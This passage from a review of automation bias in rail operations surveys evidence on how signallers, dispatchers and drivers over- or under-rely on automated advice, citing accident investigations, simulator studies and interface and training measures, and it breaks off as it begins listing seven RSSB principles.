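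Seeing a recommendation first can change how people reason. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested how 32 professional pilots chose another airport after an emergency such as a technical failure. They suspected that pilots who saw a recommended airport would reason backwards from it, looking for grounds to accept it. They therefore compared a system that recommended up to three airports with one that made no recommendations but pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. A third version did both, and a fourth used no AI.

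Pilots with the continuous information thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, which supports the suspicion. Over-reliant choices varied from one in eight to six in eight between conditions, but the numbers are so small that a few individuals could account for much of the difference. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence of how pilots reason than of how often they make errors. Dispatchers also have a mental picture of the traffic before any conflict arises, and a warning that a side track is nearly full makes more use of that picture than a list of finished answers does.

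### A cruise ship off Nantucket and a test car in Arizona

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the navigation error to a cable that had come loose from the ship's satellite navigation antenna within about an hour of departure. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current, and the autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours.

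Small letters on the receiver's display showed the change, but the main bridge display gave no continuing alarm. The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but they used the same receiver that was feeding the autopilot, so the plots always matched the planned course. A second radio navigation system on the bridge could have exposed the error, but the officers did not check it. As the ship approached the coast, one officer mistook a radar echo for the buoy he expected to find. Another did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had.

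The investigators named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause, along with poor training and poor equipment design. As in the Cambrian failure, a check drew on the faulty source. But here the officers had independent evidence available, and they misread or ignored it over many hours when nobody was especially busy. This makes the case a clearer example of automation bias. The errors were mostly omissions, because the crew took the absence of an alarm to mean that all was well.

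A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 showed the danger of passive supervision on the roads. A test car that Uber was operating in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a wide road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver, who was there to take over if anything went wrong, had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

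The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's failure to watch the road, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and lacking adequate measures against complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The driver had nothing to accept or reject and could only interrupt the system. The dispatcher watching ÖBB's countdown and the driver of a GoA2 train on a quiet line are in a similar position, because long periods without needing to intervene leave them poorly prepared to do so within a few seconds.

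### Is it bias or hindsight?

A critic could say that people label sensible behaviour "automation bias" after it has gone wrong. If advice is right 98% of the time, a busy dispatcher can reasonably accept it without checking, even though it will be wrong in about one case in 50. The dispatcher behaves the same way in the other 49 cases, and nobody objects because the advice is right.

This is a fair criticism of conclusions drawn from accidents alone. Investigators study the *Royal Majesty* because it ran aground. Because they don't study voyages on which officers were just as casual but the antenna cable stayed in place, they cannot say how much checking would have been reasonable.

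Experiments with a comparison group are harder to dismiss. Skitka's students with the aid missed more than 13 times as many of the unannounced events as those without it, and this comparison does not depend on hindsight. If they were saving their attention for other work, as the critic might argue, Skitka measured no benefit from it. Their joystick tracking was not significantly better, and they reported the same effort and difficulty as the students without the aid. They still scored better overall, so using the aid was sensible even if they relied on it too heavily.

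Requiring that contradicting evidence was available also protects against hindsight. An investigator would need to know what the dispatcher's screens showed, and how long the dispatcher had to look at them, before calling the dispatcher's acceptance of the system's advice biased. If the only contradicting fact was in an engineer's notebook, or the dispatcher had only four seconds to look, the fault lies in the design of the work.

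An amount of checking that is sensible for a dispatcher may be too little for the railway. The dispatcher bears the whole burden of every check, in time and waiting trains, while most of the risk of an error falls on passengers and track workers. A dispatcher who weighs only the consequences they usually see will check too little, even if their reasoning is sound.

For a safety case, it hardly matters whether the word "bias" is fair. Anna may have excellent reasons for accepting all 50 recommendations, but she stops none of the wrong ones. If the safety argument assumes that the dispatcher will stop nine out of ten wrong recommendations, that assumption is false in her control room.

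## Evidence from rail control rooms and driving cabs

Railway researchers have mostly measured how hard staff feel they are working, how closely they watch their screens and how much they say they trust the equipment. These measurements bear only indirectly on automation bias. To find out how many wrong recommendations a working dispatcher accepts, researchers would have to plant errors in the advice and count. However, most of the existing measurements come from people who run trains for a living, using equipment much like their own.

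### Six signallers and three levels of automation

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, describes an experiment with six signallers who had each worked at a large London signal box for at least five years. The experiment used a training simulator that showed an area and a timetable they handled every day.

Each signaller worked through the same half-hour of traffic three times, in varying order. In one run they set every route by hand. In another they could use auto-routes, a function that sends each arriving train along the same fixed path until the signaller cancels it. In the third they had automatic route setting, which works from the timetable and resolves conflicts between trains. Halfway through each run, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it.

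The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable. An observer recorded what each signaller was doing, counting sitting up to watch the screens as active monitoring and sitting back as passive monitoring.

| Average | By hand | Auto-routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
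| Workload after the closure (1 to 9) | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Timetable score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Passive monitoring per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |
| Using the trackball per 15 minutes | 389 seconds | 185 seconds | 108 seconds |

With automatic route setting, the six signallers had the lowest workload and the highest average timetable score, and their scores varied least. However, the difference in average score between automatic route setting and auto-routes was not statistically significant, and two of the six scored higher with auto-routes.

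Automatic route setting also helped less once the platform had closed. Before the closure, workload was 1.54 points lower with it than with auto-routes. Afterwards the difference was 0.68 points, because signallers who had been doing very little had to route trains by hand. Human factors researchers call this clumsy automation, meaning automation that saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot.

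The monitoring figures are harder to interpret. Signallers with automatic route setting sat back for an average of about six minutes in every 15, but the standard deviation was four and a half minutes, so some hardly sat back at all and others did so most of the time. Balfe and colleagues regard sitting back as a useful, less demanding way to keep track of the traffic, and most of the signallers sat up again when the platform closed, so sitting back doesn't necessarily mean missing things.

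The researcher told the signallers about the closure, so none of them had to discover that the software was about to send a train to a closed platform. The results show that experienced signallers can manage automation when they know where it will go wrong, but not whether they would notice an unexpected error.

The researchers also avoided disruptions that would require signallers to apply the operating rules, partly because of ethical concerns about participants misapplying them. A wrong recommendation is most likely to get past the interlocking in those situations. Because the simulator gave only one score for each half-hour, the results don't show whether automation improved punctuality after the closure or only before it.

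### Hard to predict and hard to direct

Reminders are meant to protect people and equipment, but signallers in the experiment also used them to control software they did not fully trust. They needed reminders in all three runs to keep trains away from the closed platform, but they used them about five times as much with automatic route setting as with auto-routes, and seven times as much as when they worked by hand.

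Balfe's thesis explains why signallers resort to this. Balfe watched signallers at work and interviewed them at their workstations. The signallers complained of poor programming, poor planning data and software that handled disruption badly. The system gave them little feedback, so they struggled to understand what it was doing or predict what it would do next. They also had few ways to direct it. A signaller who wants train 1234 to wait for train 567 can put a reminder on 1234's signal, but this only blocks the route. The signaller cannot use the reminder to specify which train should go first, and has to remember to remove it.

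*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) discusses definitions in which trust in automation begins with an accurate mental model, which is a person's idea of how the system works and what it will do. A signaller without an accurate model can hardly judge when to trust the software. Balfe's observations also linked some aspects of signallers' trust to how often they intervened.

A recommendation system avoids part of this problem because the dispatcher can see each proposed action before accepting it. But an optimiser that plans for a dozen trains at once is no easier to predict than automatic route setting, and its users could also develop workarounds. A dispatcher might, for example, understandably enter a false closure to stop the software from suggesting a particular track, and the software's calculations would then rely on false data.

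### What incident records add

For its 2020 class investigation, RAIB observed and interviewed signallers at four locations and classified the causes in 39 investigation reports. It found that signallers using automatic route setting could feel detached from their work because they were less actively involved in it and received limited feedback on the system's decisions.

The incident figures are more favourable to automation. Computer workstations, where automatic route setting is most common, accounted for 116 of the 333 incidents that RAIB could assign to a type of signal box. They accounted for only 4 of the 31 operational irregularities, a category that includes routing one train towards another. About 11 would have matched their share of all incidents. RAIB suggests that automatic route setting may be the reason, but warns that the types of signal box differ in other ways, such as how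 many level crossings they supervise.

Experiential knowledge was the factor RAIB found most often in the 39 reports. It consists of the informal strategies and facts that experienced signallers use beyond the written procedures, such as how long a train really takes between two stations. It was particularly prominent at workstations. Britain's rail regulator closed RAIB's recommendation on the subject in June 2025, after Network Rail, which runs the British network, commissioned two research projects and built their findings into signaller training.

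A signaller would also use experiential knowledge to recognise a bad recommendation. If software makes most of the routine decisions, new staff will have fewer opportunities to acquire that knowledge. The incident records cannot show whether this is already happening, because they contain no comparison of signallers who learned the job with automation and those who learned it without.

RAIB's findings on workload are relevant to any control room about to introduce advisory software. Network Rail estimates the workload at a new workstation before it opens, but its methods do not capture thinking, planning and monitoring, so they may underestimate the real demand. Checking a recommendation is almost entirely this kind of work. RAIB also found that performance can be particularly vulnerable when workload rises suddenly after a quiet period, as it did in the London simulator.

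### Seven Dutch teams and automatic trains

The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Dutch control-room staff worked for the first time with a traffic management system connected to ATO. Each team had two traffic controllers (signallers with some of a dispatcher's powers), a network controller (who replans and cancels trains) and a driver. The controllers sat together at ProRail's simulation centre in Utrecht. The driver used a simulator in another room and could speak to them by telephone.

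Seven teams took part, made up of 26 people (13 traffic controllers, 6 network controllers and 7 drivers). A simulation expert filled in for absent staff. The teams controlled the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which includes Schiphol Airport station.

Each team first worked through two scenarios with trains running as they do today. In the delay scenario, several trains were 6, 7 or 10 minutes late and held up others. In the disruption scenario, after ten normal minutes, a police operation kept a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. The team then repeated both scenarios with every train running at GoA2. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale after each session.

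| Average workload (1 to 7) | Delay, today's trains | Delay, ATO | Disruption, today's trains | Disruption, ATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

ATO significantly increased workload for control-room staff in the delay scenario. The smaller increase during disruption could have been due to chance. Not everyone answered every time. The delay figures for traffic controllers come from 13 people in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and only three drivers rated the delay scenario with ATO.

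The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the new trains and Dutch working practice. Currently, when a train is late, the traffic controller changes when its route will be set but not its planned times. An automatic train drives to the planned times, so somebody has to change the plan itself, and that task fell to the network controller. Staff had more to do and had to divide the work in an unfamiliar way. They judged the current version unacceptable for operational use.

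But the prototype lacked functions that might have helped. The TMS did not detect or resolve conflicts, and the trackside ATO equipment did not adjust the trains' timings to avoid them. Participants said they needed more decision support for several kinds of planning conflict. The extra workload is therefore not evidence against recommendation software and, if anything, suggests that automatic trains will increase the demand for it.

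The fixed order of the sessions is a weakness, because everybody worked with the automatic trains second, in scenarios they had already seen. Traffic controllers agreed that this made the later sessions easier (an average of 4.2 out of 5). Familiarity should therefore have lowered their workload, which makes the increase more convincing. However, workload may also have risen because the new functions were unfamiliar, the simulator had faults, and the staff had already worked through two sessions that day. Only 5 of the 13 traffic controllers, and none of the network controllers, knew the area beforehand.

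Average trust across all roles fell over the day from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, a change that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Trust appeared to fall more in the control room than in the cab, but the differences between roles were not significant. The standard deviations reported for individual roles range from 1.5 to 4.1, and most are larger than a five-point scale allows, so those figures need particular caution.

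The fall in trust is not necessarily a bad result, because the participants may have formed a more accurate opinion of the system after using it for several hours. It was an early prototype, and technical problems sometimes interrupted the session. Because of these interruptions, the researchers did not analyse how well the staff performed. They also did not include any deliberately wrong advice. The simulation therefore measured workload and trust, but it cannot show whether anyone would have followed a bad recommendation.

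In the discussions afterwards, traffic controllers said they sometimes find mistakes in the plan, such as a train planned at 100 km/h when its rolling stock is only allowed to run at 80 km/h. They wondered how ATO would deal with that. A recommendation system that uses the same plan would make the same mistake, and an experienced controller who already knows the train would be well placed to catch it.

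### Drivers who supervise

At GoA2, the driver watches the equipment that drives the train and takes over if that equipment fails. Young (2022), an RAIB inspector, calls it a myth that automation makes a task easier. Young gives the example of a car on autopilot, where the driver must watch the road and also work out what the system is doing from only a small icon.

Drivers in the Dutch simulation had a similar complaint. Some wanted the display to show what ATO would do next, for instance when it would brake, because they would still be responsible for the train. They also listed boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill among the risks. These were opinions from test drivers who all had previous experience of ATO and spent only about an hour with it in the simulation.

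Young (2019) reports in *Railway automation* that people become worse at detecting problems after only 20 to 30 minutes of monitoring. This loss of vigilance is separate from the effects of having too little to do. However, the figure comes from general human factors research, and the results for train drivers are less clear.

In *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, Brandenburger and Wittkowski tested 26 train drivers in a two-hour simulator study with both manual and automated driving. Physical measurements and the drivers' own ratings both showed that fatigue increased significantly over time, but the study found no effect of automation.

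One possible explanation is that manual driving has already become largely a monitoring task. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich cite eye-tracking studies in which drivers using ETCS watched the cab display continuously and glanced at the track only a few times. If this work is already monotonous, adding ATO may make little difference to fatigue. The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The reported results do not cover missed faults, which are a separate matter from fatigue.

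Evidence on how quickly a driver can take over is weaker still. *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* reports a takeover experiment in which no participant was a professional high-speed train driver. The researchers asked participants to stay focused for a 20-minute run, but real drives usually last an hour or more. The run therefore ended at about the time vigilance starts to fall, according to Young's figure. The measured takeover times are probably a poor guide to how quickly a tired driver would take over in the second hour of a quiet night shift.

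Loss of skill is the least well measured of the three. In another chapter of the report on the Dutch simulation, Holmgren analyses drivers' tasks on a Swedish line and predicts both loss of skill and slower reactions to system failures. Holmgren based the analysis on current practice and published research, and recommends checking its conclusions through expert workshops or field observation. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test the same drivers' manual driving before and after months of ATO.

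### Accidents and misplaced reliance

Accident reports cover the rare, serious events that a short simulation misses. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) reviews 13 accidents and incidents involving in-cab warning systems or automatic train control. It identifies over-reliance and complacency as significant factors in four, though some of these cases are more convincing than others.

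At Southall, west London, in 1997, the equipment that should have sounded a warning in the cab of a high-speed train was not working. The driver passed a series of caution signals without slowing down while he got his bag ready for the end of the journey, and reacted only when he saw a freight train ahead. Seven people died in the collision. This resembles an omission error, because the signals were visible and the driver did not act without the warning, but distraction may explain it equally well.

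In the 1996 collision at Shady Grove, near Washington, any over-reliance on automation was by those who insisted on using it, not by the driver. Trains were overrunning stations in icy weather, and the driver, who correctly judged that the automatic speed control could not cope, asked for permission to turn it off. The request was refused, and the train slid into another one standing at the station.

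The 2009 train collision in Washington, which killed nine people, was mainly a case of failed equipment and useless alarms. A faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, and another train ran into it. The driver of the moving train saw the stopped train and applied the emergency brake, but too late. According to the US investigators, the system routinely produced so many track circuit alarms that operators could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming.

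The fourth accident, at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killed 31 people and shows a different problem. The warning system sounded the same horn for caution and stop signals, and drivers pressed a button to acknowledge it. The driver had cancelled the horn for several caution signals, then did the same at a red one. When a Queensland train passed a red signal in 2018, Australian investigators found that the driver had almost certainly acknowledged the warning automatically. In a Korean collision in 2014, acknowledging the alarm also prevented the emergency brake from applying.

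This habit is perhaps the closest parallel in the cab to accepting recommendations on a screen. A dispatcher who has accepted 49 recommendations with good results might accept the fiftieth without taking it in.

Ahmadi Rad and colleagues describe a smaller British study from 2020, in which Young examined three RAIB investigations and identified mental models, trust or reliance, and workload as the main ways automation affected its users. The cases included the loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines and an incident at Llanbadarn, on the same lines, on 19 June 2011.

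In an incident investigated by RAIB (2012), a train ran onto an automatic level crossing while the barriers were still raised. Nobody was on the crossing. ETCS had no connection to the crossing, so the driver had to watch the cab display and also check a separate trackside signal that showed whether the barriers had worked. The driver was concentrating on the display because the train was changing ETCS modes, and noticed the signal too late to stop. One of RAIB's six recommendations dealt with how drivers use the information screens.

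Llanbadarn is better evidence of divided attention than of excessive trust. It also shows how a display can draw attention away from a hazard even when its information is accurate. An advisory screen in a control room could do the same if the warning about a crossing appeared elsewhere.

Three reports are enough to identify ways that reliance goes wrong, but not to estimate how often it does. The same is true of Ahmadi Rad and colleagues' 13 cases, which they chose because automation was involved. Their review also contains mistakes, such as listing a derailment on London's Docklands Light Railway among the American accidents, so the original investigation reports are more reliable for details.

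### Ignoring a correct warning

The worst accident in the review caused by too little trust happened near Haft-Khan station in Iran in 2016. A passenger train had stopped with a brake fault, and a second train halted at a red signal behind it. Before the problem was resolved, a new operator took over in the control centre at a shift change. The automatic train control system showed that the track ahead was occupied, but the operator assumed this was another fault and gave the second driver spoken permission to switch the system off and continue. The second train hit the first at 132 km/h, and 47 people died.

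The system had reported about 2,000 errors since it began operating in March 2014, or two to three a day. Staff had learned from experience that its warnings were usually false, so their distrust was reasonable, even though ignoring this warning was disastrous. Telling operators to trust the system more would not have solved the problem while it kept producing false alarms.

The case also shows that under-reliance can be as dangerous as over-reliance when the message is a warning. A dispatcher who rejects good advice about which train should go first usually causes a few minutes of delay, but rejecting a correct warning about an occupied track can remove the last protection, especially if the same person can authorise the driver to switch off the automatic brake.

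### The missing experiment

None of this research gave railway staff wrong recommendations and counted how many they accepted. No published trial appears to have done this with signallers, dispatchers or drivers using a learned system, although a supplier or railway may have run one privately. The most direct measurements of over-reliance still come from people outside the railway, including pilots, doctors and the students in Skitka's experiments.

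General figures for human reliability cannot fill this gap. RAIB cites industry values above 99% for reliability on typical signalling tasks, but notes that external factors can multiply the probability of error many times. Setting a familiar route correctly is a very different task from recognising one wrong recommendation among 50, so a safety case that used the 99% figure for both would assume a success rate for the second that nobody has measured.

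The London experiment could be adapted without much difficulty. It already had experienced signallers, a realistic simulator and a comparison with manual working. The researchers would also have needed to let the software make some unannounced mistakes and record which ones the signallers noticed. Staff time may be the greater obstacle, as Balfe and colleagues could recruit only six signallers because the signal box was short-staffed.

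### Too little reliance or too much

The evidence suggests that control room staff and drivers tend to make different errors. Signallers restrict automatic route setting with reminders, DB InfraGO's dispatchers leave recommendations unused (partly for lack of time), and trust fell among the Dutch teams. In the cab, the recurring problem is that drivers acknowledge a warning without acting on it, or do not react because no warning sounds. The two sets of evidence are not strictly comparable, because researchers have studied control rooms mainly through ordinary work and cabs mainly through accidents.

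Even so, the difference has a plausible explanation. Automatic route setting often makes poor decisions during disruption, and the signaller sees the results. A cab warning system seldom fails, and most of its warnings require only a routine response. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues likewise conclude from their cases that false alarms lead people to ignore a system, while high reliability can make them complacent.

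If this is right, reliance on a recommendation system will change as the system improves. Dispatchers might reject too much advice at first, when track data are incomplete and the advice is often impractical, then accept too much a year later, when the data are better and the advice has long been good. The published rail studies cannot confirm this because each covers only a few hours or a single day in the simulator. But a low acceptance rate in the first months of a pilot does not guarantee that staff will still be sceptical later.

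Staff may also judge one function by their experience of another. A dispatcher who has seen many poor suggestions about train order could start to dismiss everything in the same window, including a correct warning that a track is closed. Reliable closure warnings could also lead a dispatcher to trust a weak forecast beside them too much.

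## Design, training and staffing measures against over-reliance

If dispatchers accept more advice as the software improves, a railway can change what the screen shows, how staff train, or how much time they have for checking the advice. Most tests of these measures took place outside the rail industry, often with members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks.

### Explanations

Explanations often make people readier to accept the software's answer, when they should help people notice errors in its reasoning. In their review of earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues report mixed results and warn that explanations tend to induce blind trust, even in experts. One group of researchers found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes that group's view that people weigh the effort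 of studying an explanation against what they might gain from it.

Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age and education. People with no help and people with only a recommendation both took about 41 seconds per estimate. Those who also saw the evidence behind the recommendation took about 57 seconds, and their estimates were no more accurate. Sixteen extra seconds on each of 50 recommendations would take up about 13 minutes of a dispatcher's shift.

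An explanation is more likely to be worth the time if it contains something the reader can check. For example, "Train 1234 is 620 metres long and the side track 750" gives the dispatcher two numbers to compare with what they know, whereas "Train 567 first, to reduce delay" only repeats the software's objective. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 17 of the 32 pilots wondered what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport. Similarly, a dispatcher probably has more need to know that ADA-PMB leaves out crew connections than to know how its solver works.

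Explanations can also help people who have time to compare many cases, because they can find patterns that a dispatcher with half a minute to judge one recommendation could not. *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation* (Leach, 2026) describes a hypothetical station where CCTV software keeps flagging people in hoodies as high-risk. A safety officer notices the pattern, and an investigation finds that the software has learned to associate hoodies with trespassing.

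### Confidence ratings

A confidence rating could show dispatchers which recommendations most need checking. Leach, who heads human factors at Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), pictures digital assistants that offer staff several options and a confidence rating (*Making sure artificial intelligence works in harmony with people*). Zhang and colleagues consider ratings more promising than explanations because ratings have repeatedly improved people's judgement of when to rely on advice. But the ratings must be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of recommendations rated at 90% are right.

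Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a good confidence rating marks 100 as doubtful, including 15 of the wrong ones. If each check takes a minute and finds 90% of errors, a dispatcher who checks only the doubtful recommendations spends about 7 minutes per error found, compared with 56 minutes for one who checks everything. However, checking only the doubtful ones misses an average of 6.5 wrong recommendations, compared with 2 when everything is checked.

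A rating doesn't reflect problems that are missing from the software's data. If nobody has entered a track closure, a recommendation to use that track may receive a very high rating. ADA-PMB's optimality gap has the same weakness and doesn't apply to a single pair of trains. For trains 567 and 1234, a more useful number would be the margin of 2.5 minutes, which is how much more time 567 can lose before the best order changes. A dispatcher who sees that 567 is still losing time would then know to be careful.

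### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposed a larger change, which he called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software filters out unlikely options but does not have to recommend any of those that remain. The user chooses which options to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. Miller wants people to rely on the evidence instead of a finished answer.

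*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports a test in which 302 members of the public judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong for half of the houses.

| What people saw | Wrong predictions they agreed with | Right predictions they disagreed with | Average time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
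| The explanation alone | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against each price range | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people evidence for every option reduced over-reliance considerably without taking significantly longer. This approach didn't help when the evidence was misleading. For one house, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone who saw it and had to explain their choice picked medium, although the price was high.

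The result is also less favourable for software that is usually right. If the same percentages applied to 1,000 recommendations of which 20 were wrong, the evidence format would stop about four more wrong ones than the recommendation format, but people would reject about 65 more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation did at least about 16 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This is probably not the case when choosing the order of two trains on an open line, but it easily could be when routing a train past track workers.

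Kornowicz's experiment was a harder test of evaluative AI, which did no better than the alternatives. One group saw no recommendation but could press two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Its members took about 10 seconds longer per estimate than people given a bare recommendation, and only 63% opened the evidence every time. Their estimates were the least accurate of the five groups, although the differences could have been due to chance. Even with the recommendation hidden, people mentioned fewer facts about the stranger when describing how they had decided than people without AI did. The groups with AI help averaged 1.6 to 2.0 facts, compared with 3.1 for those without.

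Differences in design may explain why the two experiments had conflicting results. Kornowicz measured overall accuracy, not over-reliance, used a model that was right in 15 of 20 cases, and required participants to click buttons to see the evidence. Neither experiment involved experts, who could have compared the evidence with their own knowledge.

### GridOptions

Experts at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, use a tool of this kind called GridOptions. It identifies power lines that will carry too much current up to 24 hours ahead, and suggests ways to reconnect lines at substations to relieve them. *GridOptions tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes how the tool combines very fast calculations of power flow with an optimiser that searches for good plans that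 differ from one another.

An operator first sees what will happen under the default plan, hour by hour, and can open a table of the overloaded lines. The operator then adds alternative plans to the overview, compares them and examines the most promising in the same detail. The last step shows a drawing of the exact switching actions.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with all eight senior operators who use the tool. They worked through 11 small tasks, and nobody failed any, though four of them needed some help. Three operators also rated workload and usability. They gave the lowest possible workload score, but the researchers had picked two of the three because they had done very well on the tasks.

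The test included no poor plans, so it can't show whether operators would notice one. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping it saves time, but they would miss any mistake that appears only in the drawing.

GridOptions is part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on railways, air traffic and power grids. In the project's design framework, Leyli-abadi and colleagues list four ways for a screen to support people's thinking:

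- Transparency makes the software's advice easier to interpret.
- Exploration lets people investigate for themselves, for example by asking what happens if 567 loses another three minutes.
- Animation, in the sense of prompting, requires people to reflect or contribute something.
- Mirroring shows people patterns in their own decisions, such as a habit of always holding freight trains.

Mirroring is the most unusual of these, and it could help with the confirmation bias that some studies of AI advice have found. According to the EU research database CORDIS, the project has drawn up 62 performance indicators, including measures of trust and workload, and 12 test scenarios, including simulated failures. Those scenarios would be a good place to include deliberately wrong advice.

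### Hints before the problem and decisions before the advice

The pilots in Zhang and colleagues' trial are the closest available comparison with dispatchers, because they were professionals working in a realistic simulator. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended diverting to Hanover, which looked sensible, but it did not account for the other diverted flights filling up that airport.

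Six of the eight pilots who were given recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Four of the eight who saw only hints about problems at nearby airports did the same, as did three of the eight who had hints throughout the flight and then a recommendation, and one of the eight who had a plain table of airport data and no AI. Only the difference between the recommendation group and the group without AI was statistically significant.

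However, after an engine failure, pilots with the AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than pilots with the plain table. In a medical emergency, pilots who had seen hints beforehand decided 82 seconds faster than those who had only a recommendation, apparently because they already had a plan and used the recommendation to confirm it. With so few pilots, the 82-second difference may be partly due to chance. But early information could plausibly both save time and improve checking, a rare combination among these measures.

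A stricter approach is to withhold the advice until people have made their own decision, or to make them wait for it. Zhang and colleagues' review found that such methods reduce over-reliance but users dislike them. Kornowicz describes an experiment in which people received recommendations only on request or after a delay. They relied less on wrong advice but performed no better overall than with ordinary explained recommendations.

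A dispatcher with ten conflicts in 20 minutes would lose most of the benefit of the software by solving each one before seeing its advice. The method makes more sense for a few decisions with serious consequences, or for the second person in a chain. One of the pilots said a captain should hold back their opinion until the first officer has spoken. Similarly, DB InfraGO could show the signaller a conflict and its possible solutions before revealing which one the dispatcher had accepted.

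### Data, their age and the colour red

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the most useful part of the system was having the relevant information in one place. For dispatchers, the equivalent is to show the trains' positions, lengths and delays beside the recommendation, with a timestamp for each item.

The loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines shows why the age of data matters and how easily a time display could mislead. A clock showing when the screen last refreshed would have looked normal that night, but the signallers needed to know when the radio block centre had last confirmed the restrictions.

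Designers also have to be careful with highlighting. The pilots' system marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Many pilots with the AI versions considered the runway safe but still found the red hard to ignore. Pilots with the plain table mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. A red mark can therefore act as a recommendation against an option even where the software formally makes none.

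For train drivers, the US Federal Railroad Administration has funded a concept called the Automation Awareness Assistant, or A3. Cowen, Haaren and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation*, describe a display that would keep a continuous record of where the train is, how it is made up and what it should be doing at that stage of the trip. If the automation departed from what was expected, the A3 would alert the driver and suggest what to do. Drivers in the Dutch simulation wanted a similar display that showed what ATO was about to do.

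The A3 is only a design so far. Cowen and colleagues left the prototype and user tests to a second phase, together with the question of how many alerts a driver needs. Because the A3 would itself give advice, drivers could rely too much on it too, and assume that the automation was working whenever the A3 gave no alert.

### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Warnings are an inexpensive measure against over-reliance. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds on 93 people who used an imperfect AI dashboard to choose job applicants. One group received a warning that the system could make errors, another received a warning that they were responsible for the decision, and a third received only general information.

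In the first task, people with the error warning opened an average of 15 detail pages, compared with 8 in the group with general information. But they chose no more of the suitable applicants. In each of the two tasks, all three groups picked an average of between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best. People with the error warning were still more satisfied with their decisions, so a railway that introduced such a warning and then asked staff whether it had helped could easily get a misleadingly positive answer.

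The notice about responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not make them check significantly more. Across all groups, people who checked more tended to choose better, so checking may well be worth encouraging, although the more conscientious or capable participants may simply have been more likely both to check and to choose well.

### Practising with failures and without advice

Training can show staff what the software's errors look like, which may matter more than warning them that errors happen. A simulator session could include a train whose length is wrong in the data, a closure that nobody entered, a route over a crossing under local control, and a recommendation window left empty because the solver ran out of time. If the live software makes one error per shift, a session with eight planted errors gives a dispatcher as much experience of failure as eight shifts, and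 an instructor can explain each error.

Briefings alone probably won't be enough. Nearly all the pilots whom researchers had reminded of the signs of a real engine fire still acted on a false warning. Practice in spotting errors should therefore include the distractions of a normal shift. It should also end with the true error rate, because staff who see one wrong recommendation in five during training might otherwise reject too much good advice at work. Two half-day sessions a year for 100 dispatchers would take 100 working days.

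Working regularly without the advice maintains the knowledge that dispatchers need to recognise a bad recommendation and to keep trains moving if the software fails. The drawback is any delay that the software would have prevented on those days. Choosing the days at random would make up for some of this, because they could also be used to test the advice. Staff would still need a simulator to practise for major disruption, because few railways would want to switch off useful software while it was happening.

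### Seven principles for British railways

RSSB has tried to turn what other industries know into guidance for rail. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2025), in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 187 papers, mainly about cars, healthcare and aviation. They drafted a set of principles and refined them through interviews with experts in AI, rail and human factors from Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The final seven are:

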